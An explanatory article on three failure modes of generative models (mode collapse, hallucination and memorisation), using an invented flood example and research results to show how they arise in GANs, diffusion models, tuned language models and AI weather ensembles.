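# Mode collapse, hallucination and memorisation in generative models, and what they mean for high-stakes forecasting

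## What are mode collapse, hallucination and memorisation?

Generative models are computer programs that learn from examples what outcomes look like and how often each kind occurs, then produce new examples. They write text, make images and, increasingly, forecast the weather. Mode collapse, hallucination and memorisation are three ways they fail. A model with mode collapse produces some kinds of real outcome far too rarely or never. A model that hallucinates presents something false or impossible as real. A model that memorises copies its training examples, exactly or almost exactly, instead of producing new ones. These failures matter particularly to forecasters and emergency managers because records of disasters are short and cover some places and kinds of event much better than others.

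### How generative models work

In *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, van den Burg and Williams (2021) describe the goal of generative modelling as learning the distribution of a data set. A distribution can be thought of as a list of every possible outcome and its probability. Nobody can observe the true distribution of floods on a river, only a sample from it, which is the floods on record. Training adjusts the model until its distribution resembles that sample, and the model then generates new floods by drawing from the distribution it has learned. A mode is a distinct cluster of likely outcomes, such as one type of storm.

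Generative models produce new samples in several ways. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as an image, and the second network learns to distinguish the generator's samples from real data. Once trained, a GAN is fast, but it doesn't calculate how probable any outcome is. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses each example into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the example from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises lists that deviate from a simple bell-shaped distribution. To make something new, the user draws a random list from that distribution and runs the decoder on it.

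Developers train a diffusion model on examples to which they have added random noise. The model learns to predict the noise so that it can remove it. To generate a sample, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, over dozens or even thousands of steps, until a clean sample remains. A language model produces text one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and picks one.

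Weather services adopted generative models to produce ensembles, which are sets of forecasts (called members) meant to represent the range of possible outcomes. Traditionally, they run a physics-based model, which solves equations of motion and energy, many times from slightly different starting conditions. An AI ensemble instead draws its members from a learned distribution. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) describes two examples. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model. Given the two most recent states of the global weather, it turns noise into a state twelve hours ahead, then repeats the process from there. Different noise produces a different member. FGN (Functional Generative Network) combines four separately trained networks and produces different members by randomly perturbing the networks' parameters. *AI and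 physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has had a 51-member AI ensemble in daily use since 1 July 2025.

### Three ways for a learned distribution to be wrong

In all three failures, the learned distribution differs from the true one. A model with mode collapse assigns little or no probability to some outcomes that really occur. A model that hallucinates assigns probability to outcomes that the true distribution excludes. A model that memorises assigns too much probability to its training examples and too little to the many other outcomes that resemble them.

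An invented river valley has four kinds of flood. Long winter rain causes 70% of floods, spring snowmelt 20% and summer thunderstorms 9%. Heavy rain on frozen ground causes the last 1%, and these floods do the most damage. The record covers 40 floods, of which 28 came from winter rain, 8 from snowmelt, 4 from thunderstorms and none from rain on frozen ground. Model A produces only winter-rain and snowmelt floods. Model B produces all four kinds, but in one in ten of its floods the hilltops are under water and the valley floor is dry. Model C reproduces the 40 recorded floods.

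| Flood pattern | True share | Model A: mode collapse | Model B: hallucination | Model C: memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter rain | 70% | 78% | 63% | 70% |
| Snowmelt | 20% | 22% | 18% | 20% |
| Thunderstorm | 9% | 0% | 8.1% | 10% |
| Rain on frozen ground | 1% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Impossible flood | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Number of different floods | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 40 |

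A common way to compare two distributions is to add up the absolute differences between their shares and halve the total. By that measure, Models A and B are each 10 percentage points from the truth, although Model A would leave the valley unprepared for real floods and Model B would have it prepare for one that cannot happen. Model C is only 1 point off, even though every flood it produces is an exact copy of a past flood, to the hour and the centimetre.

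One number is therefore not enough, and Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, proposed three. They measure fidelity (whether the generated examples look real), diversity (whether they cover the variety of real ones) and generalisation (whether they are new). Poor diversity corresponds to mode collapse, poor fidelity to hallucination and poor generalisation to memorisation. Generalisation needs its own measure because a model can score perfectly on fidelity and diversity just by resampling its training data. Alaa and colleagues describe a partly memorising model as one that produces something new with probability A and otherwise takes a training example and adds a little noise. They also found that the winner of a 2020 competition to create artificial intensive-care records, which had 16 entries, had simply added random noise to the records of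 real patients.

The failures can occur together. Model C memorises, and it also leaves out the rarest flood because the record contains none. Early research on GANs also linked mode collapse and memorisation, according to *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026): a generator that produces only a narrow range of samples can falsely appear to have generalised while it copies its training set. The same paper cites evidence that diffusion models can expose more of their training data than GANs do, so switching to a newer family of model does not remove the problem.

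### Sparse data and biased data

Data are sparse when they contain too few examples of some outcome for a model to learn how often it occurs or what it looks like. In the invented valley, a record of 40 floods will contain no flood on frozen ground about two times in three (0.99 to the power of 40 is 0.67). If the record contains one such flood, it makes up 2.5% of the record, two and a half times its true share of 1%, and the model has only one example to learn from. A longer record helps with both problems.

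Data are biased when some outcomes or places appear in them more or less often, or differently, than in reality. Suppose half of all floods on frozen ground go unrecorded because they destroy the gauges. These floods will then make up about 0.5% of the record, half their true share, and a model that learns the record perfectly will repeat the error. A longer record collected the same way would reduce the random error in the model's estimate but not the bias.

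Some failures seem to come from neither. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a diffusion model to forecast sea level two to twelve weeks ahead at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. For each gauge on its own, the 500-member ensemble beat random draws from past values for the same week of the year. But it did worse than those draws at capturing how the gauges vary together. The mismatch was largest for Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, where sea levels are already closely correlated and the model appears to have made the correlation too strong. A planner who needs to know whether two cities will flood at once would have been better off using the historical draws.

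To see whether more data would help, Howard and Barnes used Lorenz-96, a small set of chaotic equations that stands in for the atmosphere and can generate unlimited data. They trained models on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years. In five-day forecasts, skill at single locations stayed higher than skill at combinations at every amount of training data. In ten-day forecasts, the extra data improved only skill at single locations. An ensemble made by solving the equations directly had a much smaller gap. That comparison somewhat favours physics-based forecasting, because the ensemble used the same equations that had generated the "real" outcomes, and no weather service has equations that accurate. Still, the result is a reason to judge a model on whole outcomes, because each water level in a generated forecast can be ordinary while the combination hardly ever occurs.

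### What the three failures are not

Mode collapse is different from model collapse, which is a loss of diversity over successive models that train on the output of earlier ones. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) describes model collapse as the drift of a whole distribution across generations of training. Mode collapse can occur in a single model trained only on real data. It can also contribute to model collapse. In *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025), the first model loses some of the variety in its data, and the loss grows when the next model trains on its output.

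Mode collapse is also easy to mistake for the smoothing of point forecasts, which give one value or one future state. Suppose a river is equally likely to crest at 2 metres or at 6. A model that minimises its average squared error will forecast a crest of 4 metres, which will not happen. The forecast misses both possible outcomes only because it is an average. The same averaging blurs sharp features in AI point forecasts of the weather. An ensemble can include both outcomes, so it has mode collapse if all its members crest at 2 metres. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) draws a similar distinction between AI forecasts that start from identical information but produce either a single estimate or a set of samples.

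Hallucination is narrower than forecast error, because a generated outcome is a hallucination only if the true distribution rules it out. If 10 of 50 ensemble members show a flood and the day stays dry, those members were wrong about the day, but the 20% chance may have been right. In a middle case, every generated outcome is possible but the probabilities are badly off. If Model B gave floods on frozen ground a share of 40%, it would be poorly calibrated, meaning its probabilities would not match how often events occur. Alaa and colleagues call an extreme version of this "mode invention" and illustrate it with a model of cat pictures that mostly draws an exotic breed.

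For text, the standard is instead whether a statement is true. Published text contains many errors, and a language model that learned its distribution perfectly would repeat them. Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI*, point out that the usual training objective for language models emphasises plausibility, while users increasingly expect factual answers. A language model can also contradict a source it has been given. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) gives the example of a summary that contains facts absent from the original.

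Memorisation is the hardest of the three to separate from what a model ought to do, because all learning retains something of the training data. Van den Burg and Williams measure it by training the model with and without a given example and comparing the probability it assigns to that example each time. Their score is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities. A score of 0 means that including the example in training made no difference, and a score of 10 means that including it made it about 22,000 times more probable. Removing an example typically changes little when the training data contains many similar ones, but an isolated example may be the model's only source of information about its region of the distribution.

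Memorisation is therefore local to parts of the data, whereas overfitting affects a model as a whole and typically results from training it for too long. A flood model could generalise well about winter rain, for which it has hundreds of examples, and still reproduce the only flood on frozen ground in its training data. Its average scores would show little sign of the problem.

A language model should sometimes reproduce its training data exactly, as with an emergency telephone number. In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish memorisation that comes from overfitting from memorisation that comes from the data distribution. Useful learning can be recognised by what models trained on different examples have in common. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) describes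 an experiment in which researchers trained image models on different samples of the same data. When the samples were small, the models returned different images for the same random input, each from the model's own training set.

### Where the grouping comes from

In *Generative AI as a Pillar for Predicting 2D and 3D Wildfire Spread*, a review of wildfire research, Xu, Zlatanova and colleagues (2025) write that generative models frequently suffer from "mode collapse, sample hallucination, and memorization", citing Manduchi and colleagues. They say these problems make the models less reliable when fire data are sparse or biased, and warn that misleading outputs can have "dangerous operational consequences" in real-time emergency response.

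The citation provides less support than it appears to. Manduchi and colleagues wrote an opinion paper that came out of a spring 2023 seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, and ran no experiments. The original version mentions mode collapse in passing, as a known weakness of GANs. It treats memorisation as a threat to privacy and copyright, and discusses hallucination separately, as part of uncertainty. It never presents the three as a group, and it does not contain the phrase that Xu and colleagues put in quotation marks. A revised version comes a little closer, adding that copied output lacks diversity and that memorisation can let overrepresented styles dominate. The paper does directly support a related worry, that large generative models have trouble capturing rare events.

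Xu and colleagues give their warning in a passage on evaluation, where their claims are better supported. Popular quality scores for generated images, such as the Fréchet inception distance, compare generated and real pictures using a network trained on ordinary photographs. Manduchi and colleagues note that such scores may miss features that matter in other fields. Xu and colleagues add that the scores cannot show whether a simulated fire behaves like a real one, and that there are too few real cases of rare, extreme fires to check a model against. They recommend expert review, estimates of uncertainty and using known physics in both training and testing.

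The claim about danger comes with no count of how often a fire model collapsed, hallucinated or copied its training data, and no example of an emergency in which generated output misled anyone. The 11 studies in the review are not well suited to providing this evidence either. Xu and colleagues count transformers, the network design behind most language models, as generative AI, so they include systems that only detect smoke or outline flames in images. Those systems can make mistakes, but they don't sample from a distribution of fires, so high accuracy on those tasks is no evidence of whether a generative model omits or invents fires. Alaa and colleagues give a better basis for grouping the three failures, because they defined and measured the three corresponding qualities. Their experiments used patient records and images, and none traced a flawed sample to an emergency decision.

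## Why do models leave out rare outcomes?

A model can leave out rare outcomes because its training data contain few or no examples of them. It can also lose them during training, or afterwards, when developers adjust it to produce output that people prefer.

### Gaps in the record

If an outcome has probability p of occurring in any year, and the years are independent, the chance that it is absent from a record of n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. As with the invented valley's 40 floods, an outcome with a 1% yearly chance has about a 67% chance of being absent from a 40-year record and a 27% chance of appearing exactly once. The chance that it is absent from a 100-year record is 37%. A record must cover about 300 years to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

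A region also faces many kinds of rare event. If there are 50 kinds, each with an independent 1% yearly chance, a 40-year record will lack about 33 of them on average. Pooling records from several places helps. Ten rivers with 40 years of data each provide 400 river-years, and the chance that a flood with a 1% yearly chance appears in none of them is only 2%. That assumes the rivers flood independently, but neighbouring rivers often flood in the same storm.

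A record can also contain an outcome but in the wrong proportion. If half the valley's floods on frozen ground destroy the gauges and go unrecorded, the share of such floods in the record falls from 1% to 0.5%. Developers can correct this by reweighting, which here means counting each recorded flood on frozen ground twice during training. In general, the right weight is one divided by the probability that an event of that kind enters the record.

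Reweighting a record to correct for missing events requires knowing how likely each kind of event was to be recorded, which is hard to estimate when the missing events left no trace. It also cannot help with a kind of event that has no examples in the record, and it helps little when there is only one. If a record of 40 floods contains one on frozen ground, doubling that flood's weight raises its share from 2.5% to 4.9% but adds no information about what other such floods might look like.

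Models tend to reproduce the proportions in their training data. *DIMCIM* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for image generators, compared how often certain attributes of bowls and birds appeared in a model's training images and in its output, and found a strong correlation. It also found that image generators could produce some uncommon attributes on request that they failed to produce by default. A model may therefore be able to generate an outcome that never appears in its ordinary output.

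### How the training objective trades one error for another

Training adjusts a model to minimise some measure of its distance from the data. Two common measures are the forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. If p(x) is the true probability of outcome x and q(x) is the model's, they are:

- forward: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]
- reverse: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)]

For continuous quantities such as river levels, an integral replaces the sum. Both divergences are zero only when the two distributions match. The forward divergence averages over real outcomes, so it becomes very large if the model gives one of them almost no probability. The reverse divergence averages over the model's output, so it heavily penalises output that the true distribution excludes, but an outcome that the model never produces adds nothing to the sum.

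Suppose 90% of outcomes follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on 0 and 10% follow one centred on 10, both with a variance of 1. The model can use only a single bell curve. The forward divergence is smallest when the model has the same mean and variance as the true distribution, which here are 1 and 10. The reverse divergence is smallest when the model almost exactly matches the curve centred on 0.

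| | Truth | Best forward fit | Best reverse fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 | about 0 and 1 |
| Share of outcomes between 3 and 7 | 0.1% | 23% | 0.1% |
| Share of outcomes above 7 | 10% | 3% | almost 0% |
| Forward divergence | 0 | 0.83 | 4.7 |
| Reverse divergence | 0 | 2.6 | 0.11 |

The forward fit generates many outcomes that almost never occur. It puts 23% of its samples in the gap between the clusters and another 10% below −3, though the true distribution has only about 0.1% in each region. The reverse fit generates almost no such outcomes, but it misses the small cluster entirely. Dropping a separate cluster with share s adds only −ln(1 − s) to the reverse fit's loss, which is 0.11 for a 10% cluster and 0.01 for a 1% cluster, so a model gains less from keeping rarer outcomes.

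A model that could use two bell curves would match the truth under either objective. Neural networks are far more flexible than a single bell curve, but none fits its data perfectly, so the objective still affects which errors it makes. Developers usually train language models to maximise the average log-probability of the training text, which is equivalent to minimising the forward divergence from the training data. This discourages a model from leaving out anything in the data, but it doesn't discourage leaving out a flood that isn't in the record, because the average includes only recorded events.

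### How a GAN comes to rotate among a few outputs

GANs don't maximise the probability of the training data, and they became known for mode collapse soon after Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them in 2014. The invented river valley, with its four kinds of flood, shows how mode collapse happens. The second network receives equal numbers of real and generated floods and estimates the probability that each one is real. Its best estimate for any kind of flood is p/(p + q), where p is that kind's share of the real floods and q is its share of the generated ones.

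1. Early in training, the generator's snowmelt floods happen to look more realistic than its others. Training therefore changes the generator so that more of its random inputs lead to snowmelt floods. The second network scores each flood separately, so the generator pays no immediate penalty for repetition.
2. Soon the generator produces only snowmelt floods. They make up 20% of real floods and 100% of generated ones, so the second network learns to give them a 17% chance of being real (0.2/1.2). Every other kind of flood now comes only from the real data and scores close to 100%.
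3. The generator can now improve its score by switching to another kind, such as thunderstorm floods. Its snowmelt floods disappear.
4. The second network catches up and lowers its estimate for thunderstorm floods, which make up 9% of real ones, to 8% (0.09/1.09). Snowmelt floods score well again, and the cycle can restart.

The cycle would end if the generator matched all four shares. The second network could then do no better than 50% on any flood, and the generator would gain nothing by switching. But the networks take turns updating, each in response to the other's latest state, and can circle this solution without reaching it.

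Luke Metz and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2016 with data that formed a ring of eight clusters. A standard GAN's generator moved from one cluster to another and never covered the whole ring. To remedy this, they calculated several of the second network's future updates before changing the generator, so that the generator's training accounted for how the second network would respond to a switch to another cluster. Tim Salimans and colleagues instead let the second network compare the samples in a batch, which makes a batch of near-identical outputs easy to recognise as fake.

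In 2017, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues changed the objective to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. In the two-cluster example, a model that drops the small cluster is at a distance of 1 from the data, because 10% of the probability must move 10 units. If the small cluster were centred on 100, the distance would be 10, while the reverse divergence would stay at about 0.11. The Wasserstein distance therefore penalises a model more for ignoring rare outcomes when they are also extreme. These remedies made mode collapse less common, but like reweighting they can only help with outcomes that appear in the data.

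### Guidance in diffusion models

Diffusion models are less prone to this kind of collapse, partly because they are not trained against a second network. However, users often deliberately narrow their output with classifier-free guidance. A conditional diffusion model generates samples to match some input, such as a text prompt or a satellite image, but the match is often weak, and guidance strengthens it.

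During training, developers occasionally withhold the input, so that one network learns to remove noise both with and without it. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026), which concerns short-range rain forecasts made from satellite data, withheld the satellite data 10% of the time. At each step of generation, the network then makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

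guided prediction = prediction without input + γ × (prediction with input − prediction without input)

A guidance strength γ of 1 gives the ordinary conditional model, and a higher value pushes the sample further towards whatever distinguishes this input from the average. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes this as roughly equivalent to sampling from a sharpened version of the distribution, which favours its dominant modes. Suppose 90% of the images matching a prompt are of one kind and 10% are of another, and the two kinds are equally common without the prompt. Sharpening with γ = 3 cubes the shares, so the rarer kind falls to 0.1³/(0.9³ + 0.1³), or 0.14%.

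Real guidance doesn't follow this formula exactly, because mixing the two predictions at every noise level isn't the same as sharpening the final distribution. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) describe three stages in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*. While the sample is still mostly noise, guidance pulls it towards the weighted average of the modes, which lies closer to the larger ones. Later the modes separate, and each sample moves towards one of them. A sample close enough to a weaker mode will still end up there, however strong the guidance, but the earlier pull leaves few samples that close. In the final stage, guidance draws the samples within each mode closer together, which removes variation in fine detail.

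Their measurements support only part of this account. With ten network evaluations per image, raising the guidance strength from 3 to 9 worsened the Fréchet inception distance from 28.3 to 39.0 (lower is better). But this score reflects image quality as well as variety, and at strength 9 it improved to 29.1 with 20 evaluations. Their separate diversity score barely changed, from 1.07 to 1.08. Using weaker guidance at the start and end, with a peak in the middle, raised diversity at strength 9 from 1.08 to 1.22, which is the clearest sign that timing matters.

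There may also be a limit to how much variety guidance removes. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution for a simplified case in which the modes are bell curves at equal distances from a centre. Guidance pushes the modes apart and also concentrates samples around the output the model would give if it started from zero noise. This pull acts like a bell curve that never becomes narrower than one of the original modes, however strong the guidance. The researchers also tested an image generator with prompts whose images split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. Stronger guidance increased the share of the version that the zero-noise image showed, so the other version became less common even though it had not been rare to begin with. Some variety remained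 even at high strength.

In weather forecasting, guidance can distort the distribution in a different direction. *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) tested guidance on rain forecasts for the next few hours. Most of the training data contain little rain, so when guidance pushes a forecast away from the average, it pushes it towards heavier rain. Strong guidance produced unrealistic extremes, covered less of the range of possible outcomes and made the forecasts more overconfident. But a standard score for whether forecasts put rain in the right places improved up to a guidance strength of 1.5, so a developer who tuned the model on that score alone would have chosen a setting that made the ensemble worse.

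Image generation shows a similar pattern. In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), stronger guidance made the first few images more likely to satisfy the prompt, but further attempts added less. Some of this drop-off may be due to visual defects that the automatic checker rejected, rather than lost variety.

Lowering the guidance strength can also widen an ensemble. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), which trained a weather model on 10,000 years of simulated climate, typically used a guidance strength below 1, which weakened the influence of the starting conditions and increased the spread of the forecasts. A forecasting service can choose, check and reverse this setting without retraining the model.

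### Tuning language models

The narrowing in language models is harder to undo because it comes from further training. After a model learns from a large body of text, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers and then train it towards answers that people or other models rate more highly. Many methods for this last step maximise a reward while penalising the reverse KL divergence from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

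Training on human preferences can turn a modest preference into near-uniform output. Suppose a model is equally likely to give answers A and B at first, and 60% of raters prefer A. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model of such choices, A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.4055. If β, the weight on the penalty meant to keep the model close to where it started, is 0.1, A becomes exp(4.055), or about 58, times as likely as B. The split between the two answers is then about 98–2, despite the penalty.

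In practice, how much a model's range of answers narrows depends heavily on its training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examined 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open language model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The researchers generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

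| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

For Think, nearly all the loss of diversity came from training on example answers, about 2.3 million of which came from just two other models. This left little diversity for preference training to remove. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model and regained some diversity when it trained on answers from a wider range of sources, but preference training then reduced it by 23 points. Because Instruct was built from Think, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of retraining, but it does show that preference training is not always the main cause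 of the loss.

The narrowing is easy to miss in the output because the wording remained at least as varied after tuning. Across the tasks, the 16 answers contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct meanings before tuning and 1.8 afterwards. If this carried over to emergency planning, a planner who asked for 16 flood scenarios might receive 16 descriptions of about two. Turning off the model's written reasoning did not restore the variety of meanings, and it made answers to harder questions less accurate.

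Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the decline on a test of following instructions, but 38% on a programming test. One study of code generation, reviewed in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), found that preference-tuned models produced a greater variety of working programs than untuned ones, mainly because more of their programs worked. Planners need to know whether valid but unusual answers survive, which they can't tell from total diversity.

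### Training on model output

When real data are scarce, developers may train on generated data instead. Doing this once is not necessarily harmful, but repeating it can lead to model collapse, in which successive models lose diversity.

Small samples often miss rare outcomes, which explains much of this. Suppose a model of the valley generates 40 floods, and each later model is trained only on 40 floods generated by the one before it. A kind of flood with a 1% share has a 67% chance of being absent from the first batch. If it is absent, no later model can produce it, because none will have an example in its training data. A kind with a 9% share has only a 2% chance of being absent from the first batch, but its share changes at random in every round and can also reach zero, so given enough rounds, only one kind of flood remains.

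In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention in *Nature* to the problem of training models on earlier models' output. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) summarises the early experiments, in which models first underrepresent rare patterns while their average performance still looks stable, and only later does their whole range of output narrow. In the simplest mathematical version, each model fits a bell curve to samples from the previous model's curve, and the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

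These results assume that each generation's data replace the previous data. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding generated data to the real data, instead of replacing it, prevented collapse in experiments with several kinds of model. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a later result for the bell-curve case. If each round adds n samples and discards nothing, the average variance settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) times its starting value, which is 96% with 40 samples per round. Keeping all the data therefore addresses the original worry about runaway collapse, but it preserves only what the original data contained.

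Filtering the generated data can bring the problem back. Developers often keep only the samples that most resemble real ones, and Qiao and colleagues studied the case where those real examples cover only part of the distribution. A hospital that sees few children, for example, might reject realistic generated records of childhood illness as errors. In their mathematical model, the filter keeps the samples closest to a fixed target. The variance then shrinks to zero even if the original data are kept, because they become an ever smaller part of the total.

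They also tested this with diffusion models of images. Ten parties each held a skewed set of real images, and in each round the selection method kept one in four generated images. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images the model covers. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, random selection had a recall of 0.48. Choosing the images closest to the average of a party's own real images reduced recall to 0.35, while a method that combined information from all ten parties without sharing their images had a recall of 0.58. But on pictures of faces, even filters that used only a party's own images did better than random selection, with recall of 0.46 to 0.51 against 0.28. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that a skewed sample is still a useful guide. The experiments did not keep the original training images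 in the pool, so conditions were harsher than under the accumulation that Gerstgrasser and colleagues recommend.

A steady supply of new real data reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator six times on sets of 128 pictures of clothing, in which T-shirts were common and bags made up 20%. Each set mixed new real pictures with output from the previous model. They counted a run as a failure if the most typical bags fell below half their correct share. With 8 new real pictures per round, 42% of runs failed. With 72, which is more than half the set, 9% still failed. A forecaster with a 40-year record is worse off than in either case, because the record grows by only one year at a time and each round would mostly reuse the same events.

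Small changes to the generated pictures also affected the outcome. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the compressed form of each generated picture before reusing it, the failure rate with 72 real pictures rose from 9% to 35%. Typical bags fell to 57% of their correct share, compared with 82% without the noise. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, because the noise made some T-shirts look vaguely like bags while it blurred the actual bags. A test for missing modes that only counts how often a rare category appears would therefore have missed the loss.

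Developers may be able to predict such a loss without running many rounds of retraining. Zhang and colleagues estimated the six-round failure rate from short pilot runs and separate single rounds of retraining. In simple two-dimensional tests, their estimates were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten types of model. For the tenth, a standard version of a diffusion sampler called DDIM, the average error was 16.4 points. Its output deteriorated further with each round, so the results of a single round predicted those of the sixth poorly.

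## Why do models produce things that are false or impossible?

A model can produce false outcomes even when its training data contain no errors. Sparse or biased data, which can explain why a model leaves out real outcomes, therefore don't fully explain why it adds false ones. Diffusion models can blend two real kinds of outcome into something that never occurs. Language models state false details when the true ones appeared too rarely in training for them to learn. A model that sharpens a coarse map, or fills a gap in one, has to supply detail that the input doesn't determine.

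### How diffusion models land between modes

A diffusion model removes noise by following the score, which is the gradient, or slope, of the logarithm of the probability density:

score(x) = d ln p(x)/dx

The score is positive where the probability density rises with x and negative where it falls, so following it leads towards more probable outcomes. For a single bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the score is (μ − x)/σ², which always points towards μ.

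*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) analyses a training set with only two values, −1 and 1. These could represent river crests of 2 metres and 6 metres. After the developer adds noise with variance t, the exact score is [tanh(x/t) − x]/t, where x is the noisy value and tanh(x/t) is the best guess of the original value. At t = 0.01, this guess rises from −0.96 to 0.96 as x moves from −0.02 to 0.02. The exact score therefore rises almost vertically at the midpoint, and following it leads essentially every sample to one of the two training values.

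A neural network tends to learn a gentler slope. When there is little noise, the training examples lie close to −1 and 1, so errors in the gap between them add almost nothing to the training loss. Developers also often penalise large weights, which favours functions that bend gradually. Chen proved, in a simplified mathematical model of this penalty, that a smoothed score is nearly the least bent function that fits the data well. Networks Chen trained without an explicit penalty also learned smoothed scores.

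Suppose smoothing affects the band from −0.6 to 0.6, and a partly denoised sample sits at 0.3. The exact score would move it to 1, a crest of 6 metres. In Chen's solution, the smoothed score moves it to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, a crest of 5 metres. If an upstream gate either holds or fails, and no flood can crest between the two heights those outcomes produce, the 5-metre crest is a hallucination.

Sumukh Aithal and colleagues named this effect mode interpolation in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They began with mixtures of narrow bell curves, for which the exact score is known. The trained models produced samples in the gaps between neighbouring curves, where the true distribution has almost no probability. This happened less often when the curves were further apart. On a square grid of 25 curves, the false samples lay mostly between immediate neighbours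 and rarely along the diagonals.

The researchers then trained a model on simple pictures that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the generated pictures broke this rule, for example by showing the same shape twice. Another model, trained on photographs of hands, generated hands with extra or missing fingers. These image results are weaker evidence for the mechanism, because nobody can write down the exact score for photographs of hands and compare it with the learned one.

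### Is smoothing the whole explanation?

Later experiments support the link between smoothing and false samples. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, trained models on three narrow bell curves and smoothed the score by penalising the network's weights more heavily or giving it fewer training examples. Both changes produced more samples between the curves. The second result matters for hazard records because it means sparse data can cause hallucination as well as omission. The association was looser on images of hands, where differences in score error accounted for 44% of the variation in the number of hallucinations.

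Bhosale and colleagues also derived a minimum for the density that a model assigns to a point at distance d from the real data:

model density ≥ C exp(−Sd − Ld²/2)

C is the model's lowest density at the edge of the data, S is the largest size of the learned score, and L is the fastest rate at which the score changes. If S and L are small, the density cannot fall off quickly, so some minimum rate of false samples is unavoidable. A larger L lowers this minimum but doesn't guarantee fewer false samples, because the actual density outside the data could still be high. Experiments give some evidence that sharper scores help, since a training method that encouraged them reduced hallucinations by up to about 25%. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) also attributes hallucinations to overly smooth scores, and tries to sharpen the score specifically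 between modes.

In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) argue that smoothing is not the only cause. They compared two ways of generating samples from the same trained network. DDPM adds a little fresh noise at each step, while DDIM adds none and usually takes fewer steps. Across 100,000 samples from a model of 25 clusters, DDIM produced many more false samples, and giving it more steps did not close the gap.

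Their explanation concerns the last part of the process, when a sample first moves quickly to the line between the two nearest clusters and then slides along it. The midpoint of that line repels samples, but only weakly at close range, so the process may end before a sample that arrives very near it reaches a cluster. DDIM samples got stuck if, with nine steps left, their distance from the midpoint was no more than about 15% of the distance between the clusters. Fresh noise helped DDPM samples escape, and adding a few noisy steps at the end of DDIM also reduced the number of false samples.

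Ashiq and colleagues proved that samples can get stuck even when the score is exact. But they also note that, under mild conditions, the two methods share the same distribution at every noise level. The true distribution has almost no probability at a midpoint, so very few DDIM samples could finish there with an exact score. The proof explains how an individual sample gets stuck, but the large gap between the methods in the experiments, which used a learned score, probably also depends on errors in that score. If so, smoothing puts too many samples near the midpoint, and the lack of fresh noise leaves them there. Fu, Zhou and colleagues likewise found that the sampling method affects how often image models draw the wrong number of objects (*Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, 2025).

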